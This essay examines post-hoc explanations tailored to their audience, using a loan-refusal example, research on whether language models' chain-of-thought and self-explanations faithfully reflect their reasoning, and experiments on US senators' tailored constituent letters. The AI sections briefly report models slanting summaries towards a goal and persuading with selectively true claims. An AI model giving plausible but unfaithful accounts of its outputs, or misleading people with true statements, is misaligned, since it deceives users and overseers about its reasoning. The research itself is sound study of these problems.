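# Explanations Fitted to Their Audience After the Fact, and Whether AI Systems' Accounts of Their Own Outputs Are Faithful

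## What does it mean to fit an explanation to its audience after the decision is made?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision given after the decision is made. Judges, doctors and banks give such accounts, as do politicians answering letters about how they voted. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on machines that explain their own behaviour, counts any explanation that comes later than the event it explains as post hoc, whatever its form or quality. The explanation can't change the decision, but the person giving it can still choose the wording, decide which reasons to mention and which to emphasize, or offer a reason that played no part. Tailoring means making those choices to suit a particular audience.

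Much tailoring of explanations is harmless. A surgeon describes the same operation differently to a colleague and to the patient, and both benefit. Tailoring becomes a problem when it leaves an audience with a wrong idea of what the decision was or why it was made. Political scientists have studied this problem in elected officials. Computer scientists now face a version of it because AI systems that write text will also explain their own outputs on request. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that these explanations can vary in terminology and level of detail with the expertise of the person asking.

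### One refusal

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a fixed formula and refuses any that score below zero. Every applicant starts at +40. One applicant loses 40 points for missed payments, 15 for a short time in their present job and 5 for existing debt, and gains 8 for having been a customer for many years. The total is −12, so the lender refuses the application.

Four things need to be kept separate. The record is what the lender decided (loan refused, score −12), and no later letter changes it. The causes are what produced the refusal, in this case the points and the cut-off at zero. The explanation is what the lender then tells somebody, and it can differ for each person who asks. Belief is what each of those people ends up thinking the lender did, and why. People can be wrong about the record even when the explanation discloses it. *Explaining Explanations* (Grose, Malhotra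 and Van Houweling, 2015) found that readers of tailored letters from US senators often misreported a vote that the senators had openly told them about.

Anyone who has the formula used to make a decision can find what caused the decision with a counterfactual test. They change one part of the input, see whether the output changes, and compare the result with the explanation.

| Factor | Points | Total without it | Result without it |
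|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −40 | +28 | Loan |
| Short time in job | −15 | +3 | Loan |
| Debt | −5 | −7 | No loan |
| Long custom | +8 | −20 | No loan |

The lender would have approved the loan without the penalty for missed payments, or without the one for the short time in the job. The applicant's debt took 5 points off the score, so it belongs in a full description of the score, but the lender would have refused the application even without that penalty. Removing other penalties as well doesn't make the debt decisive, because removing either of the larger ones brings the total above zero with the debt still counted.

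Testing one factor at a time can miss factors that mattered. If missed payments and the short job had each taken 60 points off the total, removing either one alone would still have left it below zero, and the tester would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### Four ways to explain it

An auditor who wants to check the lender's work gets the whole table, with the starting score and the cut-off.

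The lender tells the applicant in a plainly worded letter that it refused the loan because of missed payments and a short time in the present job. The letter leaves out the score, the applicant's debt and the points added for being a long-standing customer. This is tailoring by wording and by selection, and the reader loses little. The two penalties in the letter are enough by themselves to cause a refusal (40 + 8 − 40 − 15 = −7), and removing either would have led to approval. However, the applicant can't see the margins. A longer time in the job would have left the score only 3 points above the cut-off, which matters to someone deciding when to apply again.

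Now suppose the lender expects the applicant to be angry. It states the refusal in the first line of the letter and uses the rest to discuss the applicant's years as a customer, which it values and which added 8 points to the score. This is compensating, which means telling people who dislike a decision about other positions or factors that they will like. Grose and colleagues use the term for what the senators did. Doing the same for an audience that already welcomes the decision is reinforcing. For example, the lender might tell its own risk committee, which is glad of the refusal, that the applicant also had debts.

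Or the lender could write that it refused the loan because of the applicant's debt. This is substitution, which means giving a reason that did not drive the decision in place of one that did. An applicant who believed the letter, paid off the debt and applied again would score −7.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) limits how selective a lender may be when explaining a credit refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on these refusals, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and does not let the lender leave out any principal reason. The lender may keep the list short, since more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The plain letter meets this standard. The compensating letter fails because it gives no reason. The letter about debt also fails because, although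 the lender did score debt, the letter leaves out the missed payments.

The CFPB gives lenders some latitude in choosing the principal reasons. One method it accepts compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people typically lose 14 points for a short time in the job and none for debt. This applicant lost 15 points for time in the job and 5 for debt, so the gap is 1 point on the job and 5 on debt. The lender would therefore rank debt above time in the job, even though debt made no difference to the outcome.

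### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have two words for the difference between these letters. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model, the trained program whose output is being explained. In the loan example, faithfulness is how accurately a letter describes the causes of the decision, and plausibility is how readily the reader will accept it.

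An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. The letter about debt is plausible because lenders are known to dislike debt, but it is unfaithful. The CFPB's rules can require a faithful explanation that seems implausible. If a lender's scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of a car, the lender has to give "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the applicant cannot see how the car relates to repaying a loan.

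An explanation can be plausible or faithful even when the decision was wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility without regard to whether the model was correct, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a model's wrong answer. They also observe that plausibility depends on the reader. A medical explanation full of technical terms, for example, may persuade a layperson but not a doctor who recognises its flawed reasoning. Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, because the causes of the decision are the same whoever reads about them. A writer who tailors an explanation to each audience can therefore make it more convincing without making it more accurate.

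Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Closer reading would therefore not help the judge, nor would it help the applicant with the letter about debt, because only the lender's formula can show that the letter is wrong.

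### Language models, where nobody has the formula

A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large body of writing and writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. It can produce reasons for an answer before or after the answer itself.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, the model first works out the third side as 13 cm, then adds up the three sides and answers 30 cm. A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output, and it is post hoc when a user asks for reasons once the answer is on the screen. (Herrewijnen and colleagues use "self-explanation" more widely, for chains of thought as well.)

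Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders in symbols. Here x is the question, ŷ is the answer, r is the chain of thought and z is the later explanation. "~ p" means the model draws the text from its probabilities, and "|" means "given".

- Chain of thought: r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)
- Explanation afterwards: ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

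The chain r is one of the inputs to the answer, so it can influence the answer without accounting for all of it. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. A model may copy the line, answer 32 cm, and never mention where the figure came from. The later explanation z cannot have influenced the answer, which already existed. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that a post-hoc self-explanation comes from a separate computation that starts from the finished answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever drove the decision. It could build a likely story from the answer alone, just as a new clerk at the lender who had seen the refusal but not the score sheet could write a convincing letter about debt.

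A language model has no table of points, so researchers run the counterfactual test by changing the input and observing the output. In the version that Sun describes, they insert a word into the input, and if the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions that word. The results are harder to interpret than they are for a formula. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that deleting a comma can change an answer, so a changed output is not always caused by the factor the researcher had in mind. Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Sun reports the objection that the test measures only whether a model's outputs agree with one another, which they could do even if the explanation and the answer came from different internal computations.

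Researchers also disagree about how much a faithful explanation may leave out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation approximates the process and loses information, so they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but not to spell out every internal step. The plain letter to the loan applicant nearly meets that requirement. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a test in recent use confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. The test marks a chain of thought as unfaithful for omitting an influential hint, although any short narrative has to compress what the model did. The loan example suggests that this defence covers some omissions better than others.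 Leaving out the debt is compression, but leaving out the missed payments removes one of the two facts that decided the case, and the lender who wrote the compensating letter had plenty of room for them.

### True sentences and a false impression

Every sentence in that compensating letter is true. The lender refused the loan, it does take into account how long someone has been a customer, and it added the 8 points to the score. The applicant could still conclude that loyalty was almost enough and that another year as a customer might get the loan approved. With the penalties unchanged, the credit for loyalty would have to be 20 points instead of 8 for the total to reach zero.

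Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) study this way of misleading people in *Artful Paltering*. They define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression. In their example, a negotiator whose firm's sales have grown for ten years but are expected to be flat next year mentions the growth and not the forecast. Paltering differs from a lie of commission, which requires a false statement, and from a lie of omission, which requires only silence. The intent to mislead is part of the definition, so a lender who mentions loyalty out of courtesy has not paltered, even if the applicant draws the same wrong conclusion.

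Language models can mislead using only true claims, and a reader who checks an account sentence by sentence will miss this. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to argue for conspiracy theories using only true claims. In about 15 per cent of cases, the model would not argue for the conspiracy at all. When it did, it kept 64 per cent of its unrestricted persuasive effect. The paper distinguishes the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggests that the two may be only weakly related.

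In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language model set-ups the same six stipulated facts, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. Even for the model with the largest shift, the balance of favourable and adverse facts moved by roughly one fact in every ten summaries. The goal had more effect on order and wording. In all 12 set-ups, the favourable facts tended to come earlier and the language leaned towards the goal, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". However, these summaries were for people who still had a choice to make, and because the scores describe only the text, they don't show how far any reader's beliefs would have moved.

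What a reader believes also depends on what they expect. *Truth and Deception* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a sender whose words cannot capture everything relevant about a situation. An untrue message need not deceive anyone in this setting, because a rational reader who can predict the sender's bias corrects for it. A true message can deceive if the reader corrects for a bias that is absent. For example, an applicant who assumes that banks always soften their refusals may hear an honest "you were 12 points short" and conclude that the shortfall was larger. According to the paper, strict penalties for literal untruths may punish statements that inform people better than a literal description would. Three things counted against the applicant for this loan, so "two things counted against you" is strictly false, but it would help the applicant far more than a true paragraph about loyalty.

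## Can politicians change how a vote is seen by explaining it differently to different people?

Votes in the United States Senate are useful for testing tailored explanations because the record is public. Researchers can compare a senator's vote with what the senator later tells constituents about it, and with what those constituents come to believe.

*Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) cites Hanna Pitkin's 1967 argument that elected representatives may go against their constituents' views if they can give good reasons for it in terms of the constituents' own interests. It also cites Richard Fenno's 1978 account of how members of the House of Representatives explain their work in Washington to the people at home.

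Grose and colleagues wanted to know why members of Congress win re-election at very high rates even though political elites have become more polarized and extreme, and voters often disagree with their representatives. Legislators claim that how they explain their votes matters at least as much as the votes. Grose and colleagues suspected that persuasive explanations helped legislators keep voters' support despite these disagreements, and tested this with one experiment on senators and another on members of the public.

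### One vote, two letters

The vote concerned a 2007 bill for comprehensive immigration reform. Senators can usually debate a bill for as long as they like, which lets opponents block it by refusing to stop. Cloture is the Senate's procedure for ending debate, and on most bills it takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Senators Prefer Cloture* (2026) describes how senators rely on it to move towards a yes-or-no vote on the bill itself. The attempt at cloture on the immigration bill failed, which effectively killed the reform.

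Grose and colleagues count a vote for cloture as a vote for reform, but a senator may like a bill and still want more time to amend it. Neil Malhotra, one of the three researchers, thinks congressional procedure helps politicians appeal to voters on both sides of an issue. *Neil Malhotra* (Chipman, 2015), an article for Stanford's business school, reports his example of senators who vote for a bill but against ending the filibuster (the prolonged debate that blocks it). They then have a vote to show each side.

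In the first experiment, the researchers sent every senator two letters from constituents in the senator's home state, one supporting immigration reform and the other opposing it. Every senator got the same two texts. The researchers then checked whether the senator replied and whether the content of the reply depended on the constituent's opinion. Chipman dates the start of this effort to early 2007, while the Senate was debating reform. Any reply that reported the senator's vote on cloture must have come after the vote, so it was post hoc in the sense used here.

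Political scientists call this a within-subjects design because it compares two replies from the same senator. If the researchers had instead written to 50 senators as supporters of reform and to the other 50 as opponents, any difference between the two sets of replies might have reflected the senators' parties, states or votes. With two replies from one senator, these are all the same, and the main systematic difference is the opinion in the constituent's letter. Some accidental differences remain, since different staff members might have drafted the two replies, but these would not consistently make the replies friendlier to each recipient's side.

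Senators were as likely to reply to constituents who disagreed with them as to those who agreed, and equally likely to tell either group how they had voted. Grose and colleagues found this surprising, and Malhotra told Chipman that one might have expected senators to hide their votes.

The paper's summary reports these comparisons without the reply rates, and a sample of 100 senators is too small to rule out a modest difference. If senators had answered 80 of the 100 letters on each side, and the two sets of replies were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The actual margin is probably smaller, because a senator whose office answers one letter is likely to answer the other. Even so, the evidence is about as consistent with a slight preference for friendly constituents as with equal treatment. It does rule out a general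 practice of ignoring or stonewalling opponents.

### What the senators added

The difference lay in what else the senators chose to discuss. Some sent essentially the same letter to both constituents. Most added secondary details that suggested agreement with whoever had written to them. (Both Chipman and the authors' abstract give the share only as a majority.)

| How the senator voted | Added for a constituent who wants reform | Added for a constituent who opposes reform |
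|---|---|---|
| For cloture | Reinforcing: an amendment allowing more green cards for the parents of US citizens | Compensating: amendments to spend more on border security, or support for enforcement at the border |
| Against cloture | Compensating: efforts to reunite families and to admit more skilled workers | Reinforcing: further positions in favour of restriction |

Three of these entries come from examples by Grose and colleagues or Chipman. The bottom-right entry follows from the definition of reinforcing. A green card allows its holder to live in the United States permanently.

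The top row could describe a single senator. She votes for cloture and tells both constituents so, but one then reads about green cards for parents and the other about money for the border. She may well have supported both amendments, and neither reader learns anything false. Chipman quotes the researchers as saying that senators show different faces to different audiences "without being openly dishonest".

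Most of this is tailoring by selection, but the facts selected don't explain the vote. An amendment on border security, for example, shows another position a senator has taken, not why she voted for cloture. A letter can therefore disclose the vote, add two or three agreeable facts and leave the constituent with no idea why she cast it. Substitution would go further, by offering border security as the reason for a vote she cast on other grounds. The examples the researchers describe do not show senators doing that.

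The letters can also be read more charitably. Somebody who writes to oppose immigration reform probably cares about the border, and a considerate reply addresses what the correspondent cares about. An office that matched its replies to the subject of each letter would produce both compensating and reinforcing without trying to win anyone over. The experiment shows that replies varied with the constituent's opinion, which is what matters for what readers go on to believe, but it shows less about motive. Sending letters that express the same opposition to reform but raise different worries, such as wages in one and border security in the other, could help separate courtesy from persuasion. A courteous office would respond to the worry in each letter, while an office looking for common ground would use whichever agreeable position it had, even if the constituent hadn't raised the subject.

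Senators may also be more open in replies than they are elsewhere. A constituent who writes about immigration has already chosen the subject, and a senator who left out the best-known vote on it would look evasive. But legislators choose the subjects of their newsletters and other official messages. *Sins of Omission* compares estimates of each legislator's ideological position based on official communications with estimates based on votes. The two are correlated, but Democrats appear more extreme in their communications than in their votes, and Republicans more moderate. Between 14 and 19 per cent of US adults report having subscribed to such messages at some point, so they are a common way to learn about a legislator. The senators' candour in 2007 isn't necessarily typical of everything that politicians send to voters.

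### What readers took away

In the second experiment, ordinary people read examples of letters that senators had sent. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a tailored letter or one in which the senator stated a position on the vote and added nothing to please the reader. This between-subjects design, in which each person sees one version and the researchers compare groups, suits the question because a reader who saw both versions would notice the tailoring.

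Readers then reported whether they agreed with the senator's position on immigration, how likely they would be to vote for the senator and how favourably they viewed the senator overall. They also had to recall how the senator had voted on the immigration bill, which every senator had openly discussed in the letter.

Tailoring increased support for the senator, especially among people who disagreed with the vote. The authors' abstract and summary, like Chipman's article, give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they don't show whether a good letter makes a hostile voter friendly or only a little less hostile.

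Tailoring had a more striking effect on recall. According to Chipman, nearly everyone who read an untailored letter correctly identified the vote, and tailoring cut that accuracy nearly in half. Malhotra told him that he had never seen data this strong, and that adding language about topics such as border control or visas for skilled workers reduced recall to a "coin flip".

### What a coin flip can mean

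It is tempting to conclude that half the readers came away believing the opposite of what the senator had told them. The figure doesn't establish that. Suppose the question had two possible answers, for and against. Let i be the share of readers who remember the vote correctly, w the share who sincerely believe that the senator voted the other way, and g the share who don't know and guess. Guessers are right half the time, so the share of correct answers, A, is

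A = i + g/2, where i + w + g = 1.

Substituting for g and rearranging gives i − w = 2A − 1. When half the answers are correct, A is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero. That means there are exactly as many misled readers as informed ones, but it says nothing about how many of either there are. All three groups in this table would score 50 per cent:

| Group of readers | Remember correctly | Believe the opposite | Guess |
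|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took in the vote | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half were misled | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If "nearly everyone" who read a plain letter means 95 per cent answered correctly, then i − w for them was 0.90. Tailoring reduced that to about zero. This very large effect could be a loss of knowledge, a gain in false belief or some of each. A score well below 50 per cent would have shown a gain in false belief, because guessing alone doesn't push a large group far below half. Offering a "don't know" option or asking readers how confident they were would help distinguish the two.

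The distinction matters because readers who are wrongly sure that the senator voted their way have no reason to check, while those who know they have forgotten can look up the vote. Grose and colleagues favour the more worrying interpretation, that legislators can convince constituents they share a position even when the legislators voted the other way.

### Inference, inattention or good sense

Their interpretation assumes that readers infer the vote from the surrounding material. Someone who reads about a senator's support for border security comes to see the senator as tough on immigration. When asked about the vote, they rely on that impression, having forgotten the sentence about cloture. The procedure could make this easier, since "I voted for cloture" doesn't sound like a statement about immigration. But obscure procedure can't explain the result by itself, because people who read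 the plain letters also had to make sense of the vote, and nearly all of them got it right.

Carelessness alone fails as an explanation for the same reason, unless tailored letters are harder to read carefully, which they may be. A letter that covers a vote, two amendments and a visa programme gives the reader more to remember than a letter about one vote, and the extra material might crowd out the key fact. A good control would be a letter of the same length padded with something unrelated, such as highways. If recall fell just as far, crowding would be the cause. Reinforcing letters offer another check. They also add material, but it is consistent with the vote, so a reader who infers the vote from it will answer correctly. If recall stayed high after reinforcing letters and fell sharply after compensating ones, inference would be the better explanation. Chipman attributes the effect specifically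 to compensating language, which favours inference, although he doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of letter.

A third possibility is that readers were being sensible, at least about some of the questions. A person who opposes immigration and learns that a senator voted for more border security has learned something real about her, and can reasonably dislike her less. The increase in support alone therefore doesn't show that anyone was fooled.

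A hypothetical example shows the extent to which this defence holds. Suppose a senator has taken ten positions on immigration. Seven favour more open rules, including her vote for cloture, and three favour restriction, so a constituent who wants restriction agrees with her on 3 out of 10. If her letter reports only the vote, the constituent sees agreement on 0 out of 1 and underestimates how much they agree. If she adds two of her restrictive positions, the constituent sees agreement on 2 out of 3, which is much too high. If she adds only one, the figure is 1 out of 2, the closest of the three to the true figure.

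So a plain letter isn't automatically more informative, and a little compensating can improve a reader's overall picture of a politician. The problem is that the politician selects which positions to mention. A constituent on the other side, who agrees with this senator on 7 positions in 10, would read about the vote and two more open positions, and agree with all three. Both readers would overestimate how much she agrees with them. A reader who expected politicians to pick their most agreeable positions could correct for this, but would have to guess how many disagreeable ones she had left out.

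This defence works for agreement, favourability and voting intention, but it doesn't excuse the errors about the vote. Although reading about border security may be a good reason to change one's mind about a senator, it's a poor reason to misremember her vote, especially when she has just stated it.

It is unclear whether the two results are connected. Readers might have warmed to the senator because they mistakenly thought she had voted their way, or they might have liked her other positions and would have supported her anyway. Comparing support among those who recalled the vote correctly wouldn't settle this, because people who remember a vote despite a tailored letter may be unusual in other ways, such as caring more about immigration. A cleaner test would be to remind a random half of the readers how the senator voted just before asking their opinion of her. If the extra support disappeared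 in that half, that would show it had come from the mistake about her vote.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments cover one issue in one Congress, and that issue suited compensating. Grose and colleagues chose immigration partly because it doesn't divide people neatly into liberals and conservatives. A comprehensive bill also has many parts, from border patrols to visas for engineers, so nearly any senator can find something in the area that will please nearly any constituent. On a question with fewer parts, a senator might have nothing to offer the other side. Results on tax policy are less encouraging for politicians. *Costly Values* (2017), which reports two survey experiments, found limits on how far a justification frees them to take positions that constituents dislike. It doesn't replicate the immigration study, because it tested appeals to evidence and to values, while compensating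 relies on the politician's other positions.

The readers were also an unusual audience. *Replication data for: Explaining Explanations*, by Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling, lists Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, among the subjects of its data. This suggests that the readers were paid volunteers who had not written to the senator. Someone who cares enough about immigration to write a letter might read the reply more closely and notice that the senator voted against their position. They might equally be pleased to hear from a senator and more inclined to interpret the reply favorably.

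Real correspondence would help to settle this. For *Who Gets the Credit?*, researchers recruited more than 100 people to write to their own members of Congress and open post office boxes and email accounts that forwarded any replies. The researchers surveyed the same people more than once, so they could account for how each person had felt about the legislator beforehand. They were studying whether a reply affects opinions of Congress as well as of the member, so the project was not a test of tailoring. However, the same method could show whether constituents misremember votes when a politician they know writes back to them.

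Esaiasson and colleagues point out another limit. Grose and colleagues measured what people thought of a senator, and people may forgive a politician who voted against their views more easily than they accept the resulting policy. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge individuals generously (the "person-positivity bias"), but this bias doesn't extend to laws. A compensating letter could therefore improve a constituent's opinion of the senator without reducing their opposition to what the Senate did.

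Esaiasson and colleagues studied acceptance of the decision itself in an online experiment with adults in Sweden, also about immigration. Participants first gave their view of a proposal to let more foreigners stay permanently, and 52 per cent favoured it and 33 per cent opposed it. They then read that politicians had either gone ahead with the proposal or withdrawn it. In one version the politicians decided without much public debate, in another they had followed the debate closely, and in a third they had also taken part and explained their thinking. Listening and explaining made people more willing to accept the decision, provided they were convinced the politicians had paid attention. People on the losing side were much less likely to be convinced.

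The Swedish result doesn't contradict the American one, because the treatments differ so much. Participants in Sweden read that politicians had explained themselves, but they didn't read any explanation, let alone one fitted to their opinions. The politicians had also explained themselves before the decision, not after it. Together, the studies suggest that people on the losing side can warm to a politician more readily than they will concede that the politics were fair. They don't show whether a compensating letter would make anybody more willing to accept the law.

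The American experiment may understate what tailoring can do, because the senators had only one letter to work from and knew little about the writer beyond an opinion on immigration. Malhotra told Chipman in 2015 that campaigns were already collecting far more information about individual voters, and he expected their messages to improve as a result. The experiment didn't test this prediction, since none of the senators had the extra information.

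Grose and colleagues find it somewhat troubling that a letter can so easily make people misperceive a senator's position, but they credit the senators with disclosing their votes and engaging critics in deliberation, even if it is strategic. The evidence supports both judgements. A senator who tells someone about a vote that person opposes has met the usual demand for honesty, and the person can hold her accountable for it. But disclosure informed readers much less than one would expect, since about half of those who received tailored letters couldn't correctly report a fact stated in the letter they had just read.

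This makes it hard to say what more the senators should have done. They could have put the vote on a separate line at the top or repeated it at the end, but nobody knows whether that would have helped. Malhotra's suggestion to Chipman was to publicise the device itself, and he thought journalists were well placed to do this because they already explain contradictions in politicians' voting records. Journalists can also collect the letters sent to both sides and print them side by side, which no single constituent can do.

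## When do explanations of past decisions fail to win people over?

Readers of the senators' tailored letters heard only from the senator, who had picked material to suit them. Politicians are less persuasive when every reader gets the same reasons, and even less so when a critic offers a different account of why they acted.

### Accounts that satisfy and accounts that don't

Kathleen McGraw, a political scientist, ran some of the early experiments on this subject. Her *Avoiding Blame* (1990) sorted the accounts that politicians use to escape blame into types, and tested how well they improved people's opinion of a hypothetical official. *Managing Blame* (1991) compared how satisfied people were with various excuses and justifications, and how each affected their later opinion of the official.

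An official's account of a decision helps only if the audience finds it satisfactory, and audiences accept justifications more readily than excuses or denials. Robison (2016) draws these conclusions from McGraw's work and the research that followed it in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*. An excuse plays down the official's responsibility for an action, while a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the action was right. For example, a legislator who voted to cut the school budget could offer the excuse that the governor had left no choice, or the justification that the cut would prevent a worse one later.

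People blame someone when they believe that the person intentionally did something wrong. According to Robison (2022), in *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, a justification can change either part of that belief. It can persuade people that a politician's action was right, or that the politician meant well, in which case they may still disagree with the vote without holding it against the politician. If the justification persuades them of neither, they have no reason to blame the politician any less.

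An average can hide opposing reactions to a justification. If one raises a politician's rating by 10 points among the 40 per cent of people who find it satisfactory, and lowers it by 5 points among the 60 per cent who think it insults their intelligence, the average change is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 point. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the justification did almost nothing.

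A link between people's satisfaction with an official's account and their ratings of the official is weaker evidence than a difference in ratings between randomly assigned accounts, because researchers can't randomly assign satisfaction. People who already like an official may be easier to satisfy and would have given a higher rating anyway.

Robison's 2016 experiments made the second kind of comparison. Politicians who reversed their position without explanation lost support, but a satisfactory justification prevented most of that loss, and sometimes all of it. Robison thinks this was mainly because the justifications persuaded some readers to adopt the new position. In one experiment, 1,550 American adults read about a candidate who had either kept to one position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill, or reversed it. Some of the reversing candidates gave no reason, some appealed to fairness,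 and some weighed the bill's good and bad effects. In the other, 1,078 people read about a member of the House of Representatives and a bill on patents, and the reason given for a reversal was either new information or personal conscience. Nobody in these experiments challenged the politician's reasons.

### Letters with long arguments and short ones

People pay more attention to a survey about a politician than to a letter from one. For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) therefore worked with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state, who sent real letters to their own constituents on official letterhead. The letters dealt with disputes then before the legislature, such as the minimum wage and driver's licences for undocumented immigrants, so they mostly explained stances the legislators had already taken rather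 than finished votes.

Interviewers first telephoned voters and asked their views on four issues where the legislator's position was likely to be unpopular. The researchers dropped the few voters who agreed with the legislator on all four. They then assigned letters at random, and any position in a letter was one the recipient had opposed or had no opinion on. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers called again with what looked like an unrelated survey.

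The first study, in 2013, involved one legislator. Half of 1,146 voters got a letter with his positions and short arguments for them, and the other half got nothing. Among the 395 voters whom interviewers reached again, the letter made people about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue.

That result didn't show whether his arguments had persuaded anyone or whether voters had simply adopted his view once they learned it. The second study, in 2014, tested these possibilities separately. Seven other legislators sent voters one of three letters. The control letter introduced the legislator and mentioned services and local achievements, but took no position on any issue. The second letter added a position and a sentence or two of bare assertion. For a proposed state retirement plan, for example, the legislator wrote that workers should have access to such a system and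 that it would help many families. The third letter stated the same position but argued for it at length. The legislator pointed out that the state's pension fund for its own employees was solvent and that other states had copied it, that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings, and that everyone who works hard should be able to count on a stable retirement.

The table gives the effect of each kind of letter compared with the control letter. Standard errors, which measure each estimate's uncertainty, are in brackets.

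| Outcome | Short justification | Long justification |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the legislator's position, on a scale | +0.039 (0.015) | +0.022 (0.016) |
| Share who agree with the legislator | +4.5 points (2.6) | +3.2 points (2.6) |
| Share who disagree with the legislator | −7.1 points (2.7) | −3.5 points (2.8) |
| Share who can name the legislator's position | +10.8 points (3.5) | +13.7 points (3.8) |
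| Approval of the legislator, among people who had disagreed (0 to 1) | +0.014 (0.023) | +0.016 (0.024) |

The opinion results rest on 2,528 answers from somewhat over 1,000 voters (1,047 in the paper's text, 1,140 in its table). Short letters had a statistically significant effect on opinion and long letters did not, but the difference between them was not significant, so the results don't show that arguments backfire. If the groups were of similar size, the 95 per cent range for what the longer argument added runs from about −0.047 to +0.013 on the opinion scale. At the top of that range, several paragraphs of argument would have increased the effect of a bare statement of the position by a third.

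Legislators' approval among people who had disagreed with them was also no lower after a letter announcing the disagreement, whichever version people received. Broockman and Butler can rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 on the approval scale. They interpret this as deference, since voters may assume that a legislator knows more about the subject than they do. The legislators were surprised by how much opinion moved. They may overestimate how firm most voters' views are because the constituents who contact them tend to be politically engaged.

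The result calls for caution because many recipients may never have read the arguments. Just over 60 per cent remembered getting a letter. Broockman and Butler accept that the arguments might have persuaded people who took them in, but consider this compatible with their view, because voters still changed their minds without weighing any reasons. That is a fair claim about ordinary political mail, but a weaker one about how reasons affect people who have asked for them, as the senators' correspondents had. Also, only about a fifth of the control group had heard of their legislator, so there was little existing goodwill or hostility for a letter to change.

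### Having reasons and having the right ones

The experiment tested whether including reasons matters, but not whether reasons work better when they suit the reader, because everyone who got a given legislator's long letter on an issue got the same argument. The legislators wrote these arguments to appeal to widely shared values.

Two voters might oppose the retirement plan for different reasons, one because she expects it to raise taxes and the other because he thinks the state would run it badly. The long letter addresses his concern by explaining that the existing fund is solvent and much copied, but it contains little to address hers. If the letter persuades only him, the average effect will look small even though the argument worked on the voter whose objection it addressed. The first survey couldn't reveal this because interviewers asked voters where they stood but not why.

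To test whether fit matters, researchers could ask voters for their main objection to a legislator's decision. Half would then get an argument from the legislator that answered their objection, and half would get an equally long argument from the same legislator about something else. Any difference between the two groups would come from whether the argument addressed the voter's objection.

In *Costly Values*, Erik Peterson and Gabor Simonovits compared how people who did and didn't agree with a politician's position on taxes reacted to appeals to evidence and to values. Support shifted slightly among the groups each message was aimed at, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out large benefits from targeting justifications in this way.

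They also found that a targeted message can reduce a candidate's support when it reaches people it wasn't meant for. When the gains are small, relatively few such readers can cancel them. Suppose a message raises support by 3 percentage points among the 10,000 people it is written for and lowers it by 6 points among anyone else who reads it. The politician gains 300 supporters from the intended audience, but loses 300 once 5,000 other people have read the message. A letter to one constituent is less likely to reach unintended readers than a speech or an advertisement, which may be part of why senators can risk sending different letters to opposite sides.

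However, evidence and values are broad categories, and a voter who likes evidence may still not care about the evidence presented. The results show that choosing the right style of argument made little difference on tax policy, but a reason that answers a particular person's objection might work better.

### When a critic supplies another motive

In North Carolina's 2016 Senate race, Richard Burr defended a proposed change to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, by saying it could benefit them financially. His opponent said the change would benefit insurance companies that had donated to Burr's campaigns. This was a counter-explanation, a rival account of why the decision-maker acted. Because it concerns motive, facts about how the policy would work don't settle it.

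Robison noticed that earlier experiments had left such critics out. The studies by Grose and colleagues and by Broockman and Butler gave people only the politician's account. Critics in McGraw's experiments could publicise what an official had done, but they didn't dispute the reasons for it. In his 2022 paper, Robison included such critics in three experiments, the last of which covers two real senators.

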